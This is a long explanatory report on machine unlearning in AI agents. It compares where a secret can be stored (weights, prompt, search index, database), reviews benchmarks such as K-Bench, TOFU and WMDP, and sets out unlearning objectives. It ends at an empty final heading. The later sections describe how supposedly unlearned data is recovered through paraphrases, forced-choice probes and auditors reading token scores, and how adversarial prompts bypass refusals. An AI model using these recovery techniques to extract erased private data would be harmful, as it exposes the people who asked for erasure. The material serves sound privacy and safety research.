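# Where an AI agent holds a secret, and what unlearning must remove from each place

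## Agents, secrets and unlearning

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act through tools. The model writes text, and the program runs any search or database query in that text and passes the result back to the model. Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned a particular thing. In this report, a secret is a specific piece of information that someone wants an agent to stop revealing or using, such as a person's date of birth, a password or a method for making a toxin. Research on unlearning has mostly dealt with secrets in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent can also read a secret from its prompt, from passages it searches or from a database, and editing the weights does not remove those copies.

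### One run of an agent

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop used in the main experiments in this area. A model alternates between a thought (free text about what to do next), an action (a call to a tool) and an observation (whatever the tool returns). The paper's Wikipedia agent could search for a page, look up a string within it, or finish with an answer. The program appends each thought, action and observation to the context, which is the text the model receives before its next step. A thought's only effect is to lengthen the context on which later steps depend.

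*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of unlearning around this loop. The test uses 5,000 invented people, including Jordan Avery, a civil engineer born on 14 July 1983. The agent has tools for searching documents, looking up records and checking an attribute of a person. Suppose Avery's date of birth is in the records database and a user asks for it.

The model begins with a thought, perhaps that it should look Avery up. This *reasoning text* is the first of six channels, or observable parts of the run. The model then calls the lookup tool, and the *tool-call arguments* identify Avery. The program runs the query and appends the record, including the date, as a *tool result*, which makes the date part of the input to every later step. A second thought may repeat the date, and if the model called the checking tool to confirm it, the arguments would contain the date too.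 If the agent had searched a document index instead, the returned text would count as *retrieved passages*. The model then writes its *final answer*. Yu and colleagues add a final prompt asking the agent to summarise, and the reply is the *elicited summary*.

K-Bench's channels overlap. The tool-result channel also includes the call arguments, so a date in an argument registers twice. A model that copies a secret from its reasoning into its answer also leaks it in both channels. To avoid double counting, Yu and colleagues mark a query as leaked if the secret appears in at least one channel. The share of such queries is the any-channel leak rate, which they write as OR(all).

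This standard is demanding because it assumes an observer who reads the whole run, whereas the user of a chat product may see only the final answer. But it is also lenient, because the observer asks a fixed list of questions and never follows up on a hint. Yu and colleagues therefore treat their leak rates as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract.

### Deletion requests and the retraining standard

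Unlearning research began with people who wanted to withdraw their data. The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records on half a million participants, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the Biobank then notifies researchers by email. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) uses one of these emails to introduce the problem. A researcher can easily delete a participant's row from a table, but must also decide what to do with the classifiers that have already learned from it.

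*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies. The grounds include withdrawn consent, data that are no longer necessary for their original purpose, and unlawful processing, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. Machine learning researchers often assume that the right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that lawyers are still debating this. They also note that destroying a whole model over one request would usually be excessive, since the model has learned from thousands of other people too. Unlearning research looks for a narrower remedy than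 destroying the model.

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with introducing the concept. Their method put a layer of summations between the training data and the learning algorithm, so that deleting a record meant updating a few sums. Bogen and colleagues trace the problem back further, to work on "decremental learning" in an older kind of classifier. A language model has no such layer, and nobody can locate the part of its weights that holds one training example and remove it.

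The field therefore judges unlearning by comparison with retraining. The forget set contains the items to unlearn, and the retain set contains the items the model must still be able to use. Training a fresh model on the retain set alone produces the retrain reference, a model that cannot have learned anything from the forget set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing weights that follow the same probability distribution as the weights from retraining. Matching the retrain reference's answers on a list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition.

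Retraining meets the definition trivially, but few developers of large models would pay to do it for one request, let alone a steady stream of them. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces the cost with a scheme called SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and pools their outputs. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last save before that item was added. The developer must use SISA from the start of training and, as Bogen and colleagues observe, cannot apply it afterwards to an existing large model.

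The remaining option is to modify the finished model. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. Most variants add a second term to keep performance on the retain set steady. Papers on language models call these methods approximate unlearning. The same label also covers methods with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model, but nearly all of those are for classifiers and other pre-generative systems. The methods used on language models generally have no such proof, and Bogen and colleagues classify most of them as ways of controlling outputs.

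### Removal and suppression

Removal deletes a secret from where it is stored, while suppression leaves it there and stops some outputs from revealing it. A method that changes the weights may do either, regardless of its name, so we need experiments to tell which happened.

Xu and colleagues write in their survey that "refusal alone does not establish removal." Two models might both reply "I do not know" when asked for Jordan Avery's date of birth, one because it never saw a document about Avery, and the other because it did but its developer then trained it to give that reply. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) includes this training among its baselines, with about a hundred ways of saying "I do not know." A test that checks only the reply will score the two models alike. Rephrasing the question might separate them, as might comparing the probabilities each model gives to the true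 date and to false ones. In an agent, the model may even write "I do not know" a few lines below a tool result that contains the date.

The difference between removing knowledge and hiding it matters most when a model is under attack. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prefer unlearning to refusal training because adversarial prompts can bypass a refusal, whereas a model without the dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it. This is a good argument for removing the knowledge, but not for a weight update that only hides it, which may score just as well when only the model's answers are tested.

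Suppression can still be the right goal. In a 2019 case that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to remove links from search results shown in member states, without necessarily requiring deletion from the underlying storage. But a filter that blocks Avery's date of birth needs some record of the date to recognise it, so the operator ends up keeping the item that Avery asked it to erase.

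Removing information from a model also does not guarantee that it will be suppressed in the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A model retrained without it has still learned what phone numbers look like and could produce that one. More importantly for agents, a user can type removed information back into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never been removed. A lookup tool has the same effect, but the user does not need to know the secret beforehand.

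### What remedy each kind of secret allows

The need for unlearning depends on the secret. If the secret is a credential, such as a password or an API key (a string that gives a program access to a service), its issuer can revoke it. This makes every copy useless, whether in the weights, a prompt or an old log, without anyone having to find the copies. Revocation cannot undo what someone has already done with the key, but it is still a better remedy than any unlearning method, and an operator who discovers a leaked key should start there.

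A personal fact such as Jordan Avery's date of birth cannot be replaced with a new one, so the available remedies are deleting the copies and blocking the outputs. Deletion can fail if one copy is overlooked. K-Bench contains only secrets of this kind: each profile has a date of birth, a home address, an occupation and an employer. People move and change jobs, but an old address is still a fact about someone. A model can sometimes infer a personal fact even after every record that states it has been deleted. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has learned from many people similar to the person who asked for erasure. If a prompt includes that person's address and demographics, the model may infer their state of health.

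Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate because much of it can be derived from harmless material. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all of that material would leave a model that knows no chemistry. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are specific enough to delete from a training set. For the rest, no obvious line separates the forget set from the retain set. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning such material may hurt defenders as much as attackers, particularly in cybersecurity, and suggest serving the unlearned model to the public while giving vetted researchers the original.

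### Three earlier benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for testing unlearning in language models, and newer work still measures itself against them.

TOFU uses 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the experimenters' fine-tuning. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and retain the others. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. They compare the distribution of these ratios with that of a model that was not trained on the forgotten authors. Their score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two distributions.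 A high value means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the models are the same. Separate questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts check whether the model is still useful.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) moved to real text, with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as the material to forget. It tests six properties. The model should not continue a passage from the forget set word for word, should not answer questions about its content, and should give no sign that the text was ever in its training data. The other three properties matter to the developer: the model should remain generally useful, and the unlearning method should handle large forget sets and successive requests. The test for signs of past training catches an error that the others miss. If an unlearning method makes the forgotten text less probable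 than text the model has never seen, the difference reveals that the model was trained on it. If a hospital has removed a patient's record from a diagnostic model, that could be enough to reveal the patient's illness.

WMDP, by Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge with roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, so that publishing them does not reveal how to build a weapon. A successful unlearning method lowers accuracy on WMDP and leaves accuracy on general tests roughly unchanged. A low WMDP score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but a high score does not prove the model dangerous, because building a weapon also requires the ability to combine that knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the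 benchmark, with papers from the hazardous fields as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

Yu and colleagues criticise TOFU and MUSE for counting a refusal to answer as forgetting. This seems right for MUSE's question-answering test, which measures how far the reply overlaps with the true answer. It does not fit TOFU's forget quality well, because that score depends on the relative probabilities of true and false answers, and a model can learn to say "I do not know" without those changing much. Yu and colleagues also object, with better reason, that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP all test a model with no tools, document index or database. An agent could fetch Jordan Avery's date of birth from a record on every request, and none of the three benchmarks would detect it.

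## Four places a secret can be stored

A test of unlearning in agents needs a list of the places where a secret can be stored. Yu and colleagues name four: the weights, the context, and two kinds of external store that the agent reads through a call. The two kinds differ in how the agent finds things in them. Yu and colleagues call each of the four a "substrate", a term that covers both the place and the way the agent reads a secret from it.

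### Definitions

The parametric substrate is the model's weights, where training has put the secret. No single weight contains Avery's date of birth. The read operation is a forward pass, in which the model runs its input through all of its layers to produce the date.

In the context substrate, the secret is text in the model's input, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), worked examples, or an earlier message. The model reads it through attention, the part of the forward pass that lets each position draw on the positions before it.

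Both retrieval substrates lie outside the model. In free-text retrieval, the store contains passages, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program computes an embedding for the agent's query and returns the closest passages. In structured retrieval, the store contains records with named fields. The agent supplies a key, such as a person's name, and the database returns the matching record or nothing. This difference matters for deletion because a record can be found by its key, while nobody can list in advance every query that would bring up a passage mentioning Avery.

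| Substrate | How the secret gets in | What holds it | What reads it | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Training on text that contains it | Numbers spread across the weights | The forward pass | Anyone able to train or replace the model |
| Context | A developer, a user or the program adds it to the input | Text in the prompt or conversation | Attention over the input | The developer, and users for their own messages |
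| Free-text retrieval | Someone adds a document to the index | A passage and its embedding | Search by similarity | Whoever maintains the index |
| Structured retrieval | An application writes a record | A field in that record | Lookup by key and field | The database administrator, and applications with write access |

Yu and colleagues store facts about the same invented people in each of the four places in turn. For the weights, they train the model on all 5,000 people for four epochs (passes through the data). For the context, they put the target's biography in the system prompt in a block of 50. For free-text retrieval, they add the biographies to an index built from 500,000 Wikipedia articles, and each search returns five passages. For structured retrieval, they put the records in a database behind the lookup and checking tools. Any retrieval store not being tested contains only the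 4,000 people in the retain set, so the agent cannot find the target there.

Many companies rent a model through an API and never hold its weights, so they cannot edit the parametric substrate. Yu and colleagues tested eight rented models and could not apply any of their unlearning methods, because every method needs access to the weights, to the layer that turns input text into numbers, or to the loop that generates the output. These companies can still edit the other three substrates, for example by deleting a record or rewriting a prompt.

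### Why K-Bench couples storage with access

Yu and colleagues call storage and access "inseparable" for analyzing leaks but give little argument for it. Suppose, for example, that Avery's biography is in a text file on a server. If the program pastes the file into the system prompt, the date is in the model's input at every step, whether or not anyone asks about Avery. If the program indexes the file for search, the date reaches the model only after a query matches the file, as retrieved text that an observer of the run can read. The file on the disk is the same in both cases, so classifying by location alone would not distinguish them.

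The coupling is less helpful for removal, because an erasure request can cover every copy that an organisation holds, while a copy counts as part of a substrate only if the agent can read it. Last month's database backup, with no tool connected to it, is in none of the four substrates, so an operator could clear Avery's date from all of them and still hold it. One database can also feed two substrates. If the operator exports its records to a search index, deleting Avery's row from the database leaves the exported passage in place.

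### Three ways of writing to the weights

Developers can put a secret into a model's weights through pretraining (the first long round of training on general text), later fine-tuning of the whole model, or an adapter. K-Bench uses LoRA, a common kind of adapter. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. The developer can keep *B* and *A* in a separate file or merge them into *W* by calculating the sum once and storing the result as the new weights.

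Yu and colleagues treat all three as ways of writing to one substrate, because the model reads the secret through the same forward pass however it got there. To support this, they tested four unlearning methods on a separate adapter and on merged weights. Whether the adapter was separate or merged explained 0.1% of the variance in their K-Score, which combines forgetting, retained answers and the agent's stability.

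This is weaker evidence than it looks. A merged adapter computes the same function as a separate one, apart from rounding, so the two models were almost certain to behave alike before unlearning began. The test shows that the four methods worked about equally well on both forms, but not that a fact from pretraining would behave like a fact from an adapter. Yu and colleagues list pretraining among the things they did not test. Facts from pretraining might behave differently because K-Bench's model learns four facts about each person in a uniform format, whereas a pretrained model may have been trained on a real person's details in many documents and wordings.

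How a secret was written into the weights matters a great deal for removing it. If a developer taught the model about Avery through a separate adapter, deleting the adapter file restores a model that never saw Avery. The removal is complete, though in K-Bench it would also remove the other 4,999 people. A secret learned in pretraining has no separate file to delete. It seems reasonable to speak of one parametric substrate when predicting leaks, but an operator planning a deletion should first find out how the model learned the secret.

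### Do weights, context and retrieval cover everything?

Yu and colleagues write that they know of no way for an agent to obtain information during a run except from its weights, its context or a retrieval call. A simple argument supports them. A language model computes each output token from its weights and its input. Random sampling may then choose between likely tokens, but it doesn't store secrets. A secret must therefore come from the weights or the input, and anything in the input was either there at the start or came in during the run.

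By the same argument, retrieval is a route into the context. Once the program has appended Avery's record to the context, the model reads the date by attention, just as it would from a system prompt. This complicates Yu and colleagues' claim that the three classes are distinct because each access reads a value from exactly one of them. The claim is true of the lookup itself, but the classes stay distinct only if we classify each secret by where it was before the run began. This works in K-Bench because each secret is put in one place beforehand. A deployed agent may resume yesterday's conversation with yesterday's tool results still in it, and a secret that started in the database is then in the context as well.

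An agent can also infer a secret that no store contains. Suppose a passage mentions that Avery turned forty on the day a certain bridge opened, and a database record gives the date of the opening. The agent can then work out Avery's date of birth. This does not refute the claim, which concerns only stored values.

Several common arrangements are harder to classify. K-Bench does not discuss them, so the classifications below apply its definitions according to how the agent reads the secret.

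A *cached prompt prefix* belongs to the context. Providers save the intermediate results a model computes for the opening of a prompt to avoid recomputing them for the next request. The model attends to these results as it would to a fresh prompt, but they are arrays of numbers, so a text search for the date would not find this copy.

A *compacted conversation* is also part of the context. When a conversation grows too long, the program replaces its earlier part with a summary. If the summary includes Avery's date of birth, it is a derived copy (one made from the original), and deleting the original message does not change the summary.

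*Context distilled into weights* is parametric. A developer trains a model to answer without a prompt the way it previously answered with one. Deleting the prompt afterwards does not affect what the model has learned, and if the developer keeps the prompt, the secret is stored in both the weights and the prompt.

A *learned soft prompt*, a short series of vectors that training adjusts and the program places ahead of the user's text, is the hardest case to classify. The model reads it by attention, so it counts as context under K-Bench's rule. But nobody can find the date in it and delete only that part, so the developer has to retrain or discard it, much as with an adapter. For someone handling a deletion request, it is probably more useful to classify a soft prompt by how the secret can be removed than by how the model reads it.

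An *agent's notes file* can fall under several headings. If the program loads the whole file into the prompt at the start of each session, the agent reads it as context. If the agent searches the file by similarity, it is free-text retrieval. If the agent opens the file by name, it uses an exact key, as in a database, but gets back loose text with no fields. K-Bench's two retrieval substrates do not quite cover this last case, because each pairs one way of looking up content with one form of returned content, and the two can vary separately.

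A *live web search* is free-text retrieval from a store that somebody else owns. The operator can block a site or filter the results, which is suppression, but only the site's owner can delete the page.

A second language model that the agent calls as a tool raises a similar problem. The secret comes from an external call, so it belongs to the retrieval class, but it is stored in the other model's weights, and deleting a passage or a record will not remove it. Yu and colleagues' three classes describe well how information reaches the model. Dividing retrieval into two forms covers the most common stores, but not all of them.

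### Other ways of dividing an agent

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's information into parametric knowledge, persistent memory and tool calls. Persistent memory includes raw conversations and anything made from them, such as summaries, embeddings, cached observations and user profiles. Grouping these together makes it easier to see that deleting Avery's original message is not enough if a summary and a user profile repeat it. K-Bench's four substrates do not represent the link between an original and its copies.

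Memory and tools differ partly in what starts the read. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the program adds relevant memory records to every prompt, while the web search runs only if the model calls it. Both would probably count as free-text retrieval in K-Bench. The distinction is still useful because a developer can train a model not to search for Avery, but that training can't stop the program from inserting a record. Lin and colleagues want an agent to unlearn "the behavior of seeking" a private fact. This goes further than blocking a particular call, but it is still suppression because the page or record remains in place.

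Their formal definition has the same limitation. It requires that average recovery of the target be at most a threshold ε<sub>f</sub> under every permitted way of questioning the agent, and that the agent's usefulness on other questions fall by no more than a second threshold, ε<sub>r</sub>. Both conditions concern the agent's behaviour, so an agent that hides a secret well enough can meet them without anyone deleting it.

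The division into weights, memory and tools also has no separate category for the system prompt, so an operator could clear all three and miss a date that a developer typed into the instructions. Its tool category groups a company's own database, where deletion is easy, with the open web, where the company cannot delete pages.

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two categories, model parameters and persistent memory. Its agent consists of a model, a memory, and functions that read from and write to the memory. After each turn, the writing function *w* adds an item *m*<sub>t</sub> to the memory *M*<sub>t</sub>, so the new memory is *M*<sub>t+1</sub> = *w*(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *m*<sub>t</sub>). K-Bench has no counterpart to *w* because its secrets stay where the experimenters put them.

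An agent that can write to its memory can restore a deleted secret, a danger Wang and colleagues call backflow. For example, an operator deletes Avery's date from memory, but the model recalls it from its weights in a later conversation and the agent saves it again. A secret can also return from memory to the weights if a developer later trains the model on conversations that drew on the memory. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the agent not reveal the target under persistent questioning, that its memory contain nothing derived from the target, that it be unable to write the target back, and that it remain useful on other data. An operator who follows only K-Bench's list might complete each deletion correctly without blocking the agent from saving the secret again.

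But two categories are too few for choosing how to delete. They do not distinguish a passage the agent finds by similarity from a field it reads by key, and a developer's prompt is not something the agent remembered. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organises leaks by the output that reveals them, which suits an auditor better than someone deciding what to erase. For that decision, K-Bench's four substrates seem the best starting point, if the operator also records which copies came from which originals and what the agent can write.

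### Which methods can reach which substrate

A secret travels along a path from its substrate to an output. If Avery's date is in the database, the path runs from the user's question through the model's tool call, the lookup and the tool result to the model's answer. If a method changes neither the record nor any step on this path, the output stays the same, at least when the model always picks its most probable token, as in K-Bench. This gives a reach rule: a method can change what an agent reveals about a secret only if it edits the substrate holding the secret or acts on the path from there to an output.

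A method that acts on the path from every substrate can still have no effect. LEACE, one such method, tries to erase a concept from a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). When Yu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, their main test model, it found no pattern strong enough to pass its own threshold and left every activation unchanged.

Where a method acts on the path determines which outputs it can clean. ECO replaces the person's name in the question with noise before the model processes it. The model then calls the lookup tool with a garbled name, so the tool never returns Avery's record. StaR acts later, when it filters the model's reasoning. By then the program may already have appended a tool result containing the date, and StaR cannot alter that result.

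K-Bench separates methods that work wherever the secret is stored from those that work only on the weights. Yu and colleagues say they measured the limited reach of weight editing rather than assuming it, but their rules apply weight-editing methods only to secrets stored in the weights. They did measure a related limit, which is that tests of the weights detect nothing when the secret is in a prompt or a store.

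Under the reach rule, weight editing is a slightly different case. Changing the weights cannot delete a database record, but the model is on the path from that record to the answer, since its output determines whether the search tool runs and what the answer repeats from the record. Lin and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B called the search tool on 96% of questions about the forgotten authors after one weight-editing method, gradient difference, and on 41.5% after another, negative preference optimisation. The questions and the tool were the same, so the choice of weight edit affected the path. However, the effect was not selective, since the rates for the retained authors also differed, at 97.4% and 48.5%.

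The matrix below applies the rule to the main families of methods. Each entry gives the most a method could achieve, so "suppression" does not mean the method works well.

| Method family | Parametric | Context | Free-text retrieval | Structured retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the forget set | Removal | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Approximate editing of weights | Removal or suppression | Suppression as a side effect | Suppression as a side effect | Suppression as a side effect |
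| Switching off an adapter for certain questions | Suppression | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Deleting text from the prompt | No effect | Removal | No effect | No effect |
| Deleting a passage and its embedding | No effect | No effect | Removal | No effect |
| Deleting a record or field | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removal |
| Blocking certain items from search or lookup | No effect | No effect | Suppression | Suppression |
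| Editing activations during a run | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression |
| Corrupting the name in the question | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression |
| Filtering the reasoning or answer | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression, except in tool results | Suppression, except in tool results |

No method in the matrix removes a secret from more than one substrate. Approximate editing of weights acts on all four substrates, but it may remove a secret from the weights and can only suppress it in the other three. The other methods that act on all four only suppress the secret. An operator who has to erase Avery's date of birth therefore needs a separate deletion for each substrate that contains it. A method that covers all four can limit leaks until those deletions are complete.

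## Secrets in the model's weights

An operator can delete Jordan Avery's date of birth from a database with one command, but can't do the same with a language model's weights. Training spreads its corrections over billions of numbers without recording which text caused which correction, so an unlearning method has only the final weights to work with.

### How training writes a fact and a forward pass recalls it

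A language model is a stack of layers. Each token (a word or part of a word) has a vector, a list of numbers, that every layer adds to. The attention part of a layer copies information between positions, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

A feed-forward layer works somewhat like a lookup. It contains pairs of vectors, a key *k*<sub>i</sub> and a value *v*<sub>i</sub>, and in its simplest form it computes

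FF(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*k*<sub>i</sub> · *x*) *v*<sub>i</sub>

where *f* is a function that damps weak matches. When the input *x* resembles a key, the layer adds the paired value to the output. For this reason researchers often describe feed-forward layers as associative memories. Unlike a database, the layer usually matches many keys at once and returns a blend of their values.

Training writes to this memory by small corrections. Suppose the model reads a sentence with Avery's date of birth and gives the date a low probability. For a weight matrix *W* that turns a vector *x* into *Wx*, one step of plain gradient descent is

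*W* ← *W* − η *g* *x*<sup>T</sup>

Here η is the step size and *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. For a later input *x*′, the step changes the output by −η *g* (*x* · *x*′). The more *x*′ resembles *x*, the further the output moves in the direction that made the date more probable. The step therefore stores an association between text about Avery and the date. Training makes a step like this in nearly every matrix at once, for every batch of text.

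*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews experiments on how a model recalls a fact it has stored. When a prompt names a person, early feed-forward layers add the person's attributes to the vectors at the name. Attention in later layers then carries the attribute to the final position, where the model produces it. If asked about Avery, the model would first gather several facts at "Avery" and then pick out the date.

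The formula for one training step also shows why the date is not stored in any single place in the weights. After many steps, *W* equals its starting value minus η times a sum of terms *g*<sub>t</sub>*x*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>, one for each step *t*. Avery's sentences contributed a few of the millions of terms, and the developer keeps only the total. Even if the developer had logged every term, subtracting Avery's would not give the weights of a model trained without those sentences, because every later term was calculated using weights that the sentences had already changed.

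### Finding a fact and deciding where to edit

Researchers have several ways of finding the parts of a model that process a fact. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes one in which researchers disturb or restore a single layer's activations, keep the rest of the model fixed, and see which layers the correct answer depends on. The editing method ROME then overwrites the fact with a small change to a matrix in one of those layers. Researchers can also mute individual neurons in the feed-forward layers and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Neurons with a large effect are called knowledge neurons.

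These experiments measure which parts of a model matter for a particular prompt. Editing those parts may not remove the fact, because other layers may still supply it. The same neurons may also be used for other facts. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites Hase and colleagues (2023), among others, who found that an edit's success did not depend on whether it targeted the weights that localization had identified. It also cites evidence that such methods identify largely the same neurons for different memorised passages.

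As an unlearning method, ROME removed too little in one experiment and too much in another. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that the model scored 24.4% on a measure of the target knowledge after ROME, about the same as before the edit. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), which used facts fine-tuned into Llama-2-7B, word overlap with the forgotten answers fell to 0.01, but overlap with the answers the model was supposed to keep fell to 0.00, as did its score on general factual questions. *ZeroUnlearn* proposes a competitor to ROME, so its ROME baseline may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. Still, neither experiment shows the precise deletion that localization seems to make possible.

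Nobody knows which weights hold an ordinary fact, so nobody can check whether a localization method found the right ones. Grading one method against another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the location before training. They divided 1,200 synthetic people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while general text updated all the weights. They built models with one billion and seven billion parameters this way, then tested whether unlearning methods would target the weights assigned to the people to be forgotten.

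The existing methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise in targeting the weights that held the secrets. Attacks brought the forgotten information back. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the correct location, a simple gradient method erased the information well and resisted the same attacks. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because the experimenters in LACUNA confined each secret to a known set of weights, which ordinary training never does. The result shows that an accurate map of where a secret is stored would help a great deal, but not that such a map exists for a fact from ordinary pretraining. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) sensibly treats localization as one piece of evidence about which weights to update, rather than as the answer.

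### Four unlearning objectives

Most methods define a quantity to minimise and let training adjust whichever weights reduce it, without first locating the secret. Below, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to question *x*, and E<sub>F</sub> and E<sub>R</sub> are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

*Gradient ascent* minimises

E<sub>F</sub> [log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

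which makes the true answers in the forget set less and less probable. The quantity has no lower limit, and this causes most of the method's trouble. In ordinary training, the push on a token's score shrinks as its probability *p* approaches 1, because the push is proportional to 1 − *p*. In gradient ascent the same factor approaches its maximum as *p* approaches 0. The method pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving, and the damage spreads to everything else that uses the same weights.

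Gradient ascent does not reverse training either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of gradient-based methods, concludes that it moves the weights along a new path and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. The model may still assemble Avery's attributes when it processes the name "Avery" and fail only to output the date.

*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ:

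E<sub>F</sub> [log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)] − λ E<sub>R</sub> [log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

The second part keeps the other people's answers probable. Its effect is limited because the probability of those answers cannot exceed 1, while the first part can keep falling without limit. A common variant replaces the second part with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which penalises the model for drifting from its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both versions protect only what the retain set covers, so they don't protect an agent's ability to call tools if the set contains no examples of it.

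*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) tries to fix the runaway push. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, *p*<sub>0</sub>, and minimises

(2/β) E<sub>F</sub> [log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)], where *r* = *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2*r*<sup>β</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>). This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less probable than it was. The constant β sets how quickly it falls. With β = 0.1, the factor is still about two thirds when the answer is a thousand times less probable than it was, and about 0.18 when it is ten billion times less probable. NPO therefore damages the model more slowly than gradient ascent. But its loss measures the drop from the original probability, and a true date's probability can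 drop a long way and still be higher than that of any false date.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, acts on the activations inside the model instead of on its answers. With *h*<sub>θ</sub> for the activations at a chosen layer and *h*<sub>0</sub> for those of the frozen original, it minimises

E<sub>F</sub> ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub> − *c* *u*‖² + α E<sub>R</sub> ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>‖²

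Here *u* is a random direction, fixed in advance, and *c* sets how far to push. The method pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless vector, so that later layers receive nothing useful, and keeps the activations on retained text where they were. RMU usually updates only a few layers, so whatever the other layers contribute to the fact remains. A prompt or a later update that restores normal activations at the chosen layer could make that information usable again.

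Xu and colleagues note that these objectives are surrogates and that forget sets can miss records that contributed to the target. If Avery's date also appears in a newsletter outside the forget set, an optimiser could reach a low value on any of the four objectives and the model could still complete the newsletter's sentence.

### What a test for removal has to include

A direct question is the weakest test, because the unlearning method has usually trained on questions of the same form. A paraphrase checks whether the effect depends on the wording. Yu and colleagues asked for the same facts in a second phrasing and found that leakage did not rise. The comparison is clearest on Mistral-7B, where the agent ran equally well under both phrasings and leakage fell slightly for every method. On their other two models, the phrasing also changed how often the agent finished, so the leak rates are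 hard to compare. One fixed paraphrase is still a mild test. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) extends the questions to adversarial wordings and other languages, and concludes that a method that does well on plain questions may not withstand these.

A forced-choice test is more sensitive. The tester gives the model the true date and three false ones, and checks which it assigns the highest probability. A model can refuse every open question about Avery and still rank the true date first, which would reveal the secret to someone with a shortlist of dates.

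A thorough test also includes questions about facts that follow from the secret, such as Avery's age in a given year or whether Avery is older than a colleague. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that private information is easier to separate than general knowledge, because nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another person's, or from a birthday. This is right about separate facts but does not cover different forms of the same fact. A model that has lost "14 July 1983" could still retain "born in the summer of 1983", which it learned from a different sentence.

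Hu and colleagues also tested what an auditor with full access to the model could recover. They trained a model on invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers for 400 people, then applied five unlearning methods. After one of them, gradient ascent with a KL term, the model typically answered postcode questions with nonsense, but the auditor recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by examining the scores the model gave to possible tokens. Raising the error on the true answer had moved it to an unusual position among the scores, which let the auditor identify it.

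The auditor needed access that an ordinary user of a chat product lacks. But anyone who downloads an open model has that access, and so does the operator who has to certify that the data are gone. Recovering the information proves that it survived, but failing to recover it may only mean that the auditor used a weak method. Hu and colleagues describe their own method as simple and far from optimal.

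### Recovery when the model changes after unlearning

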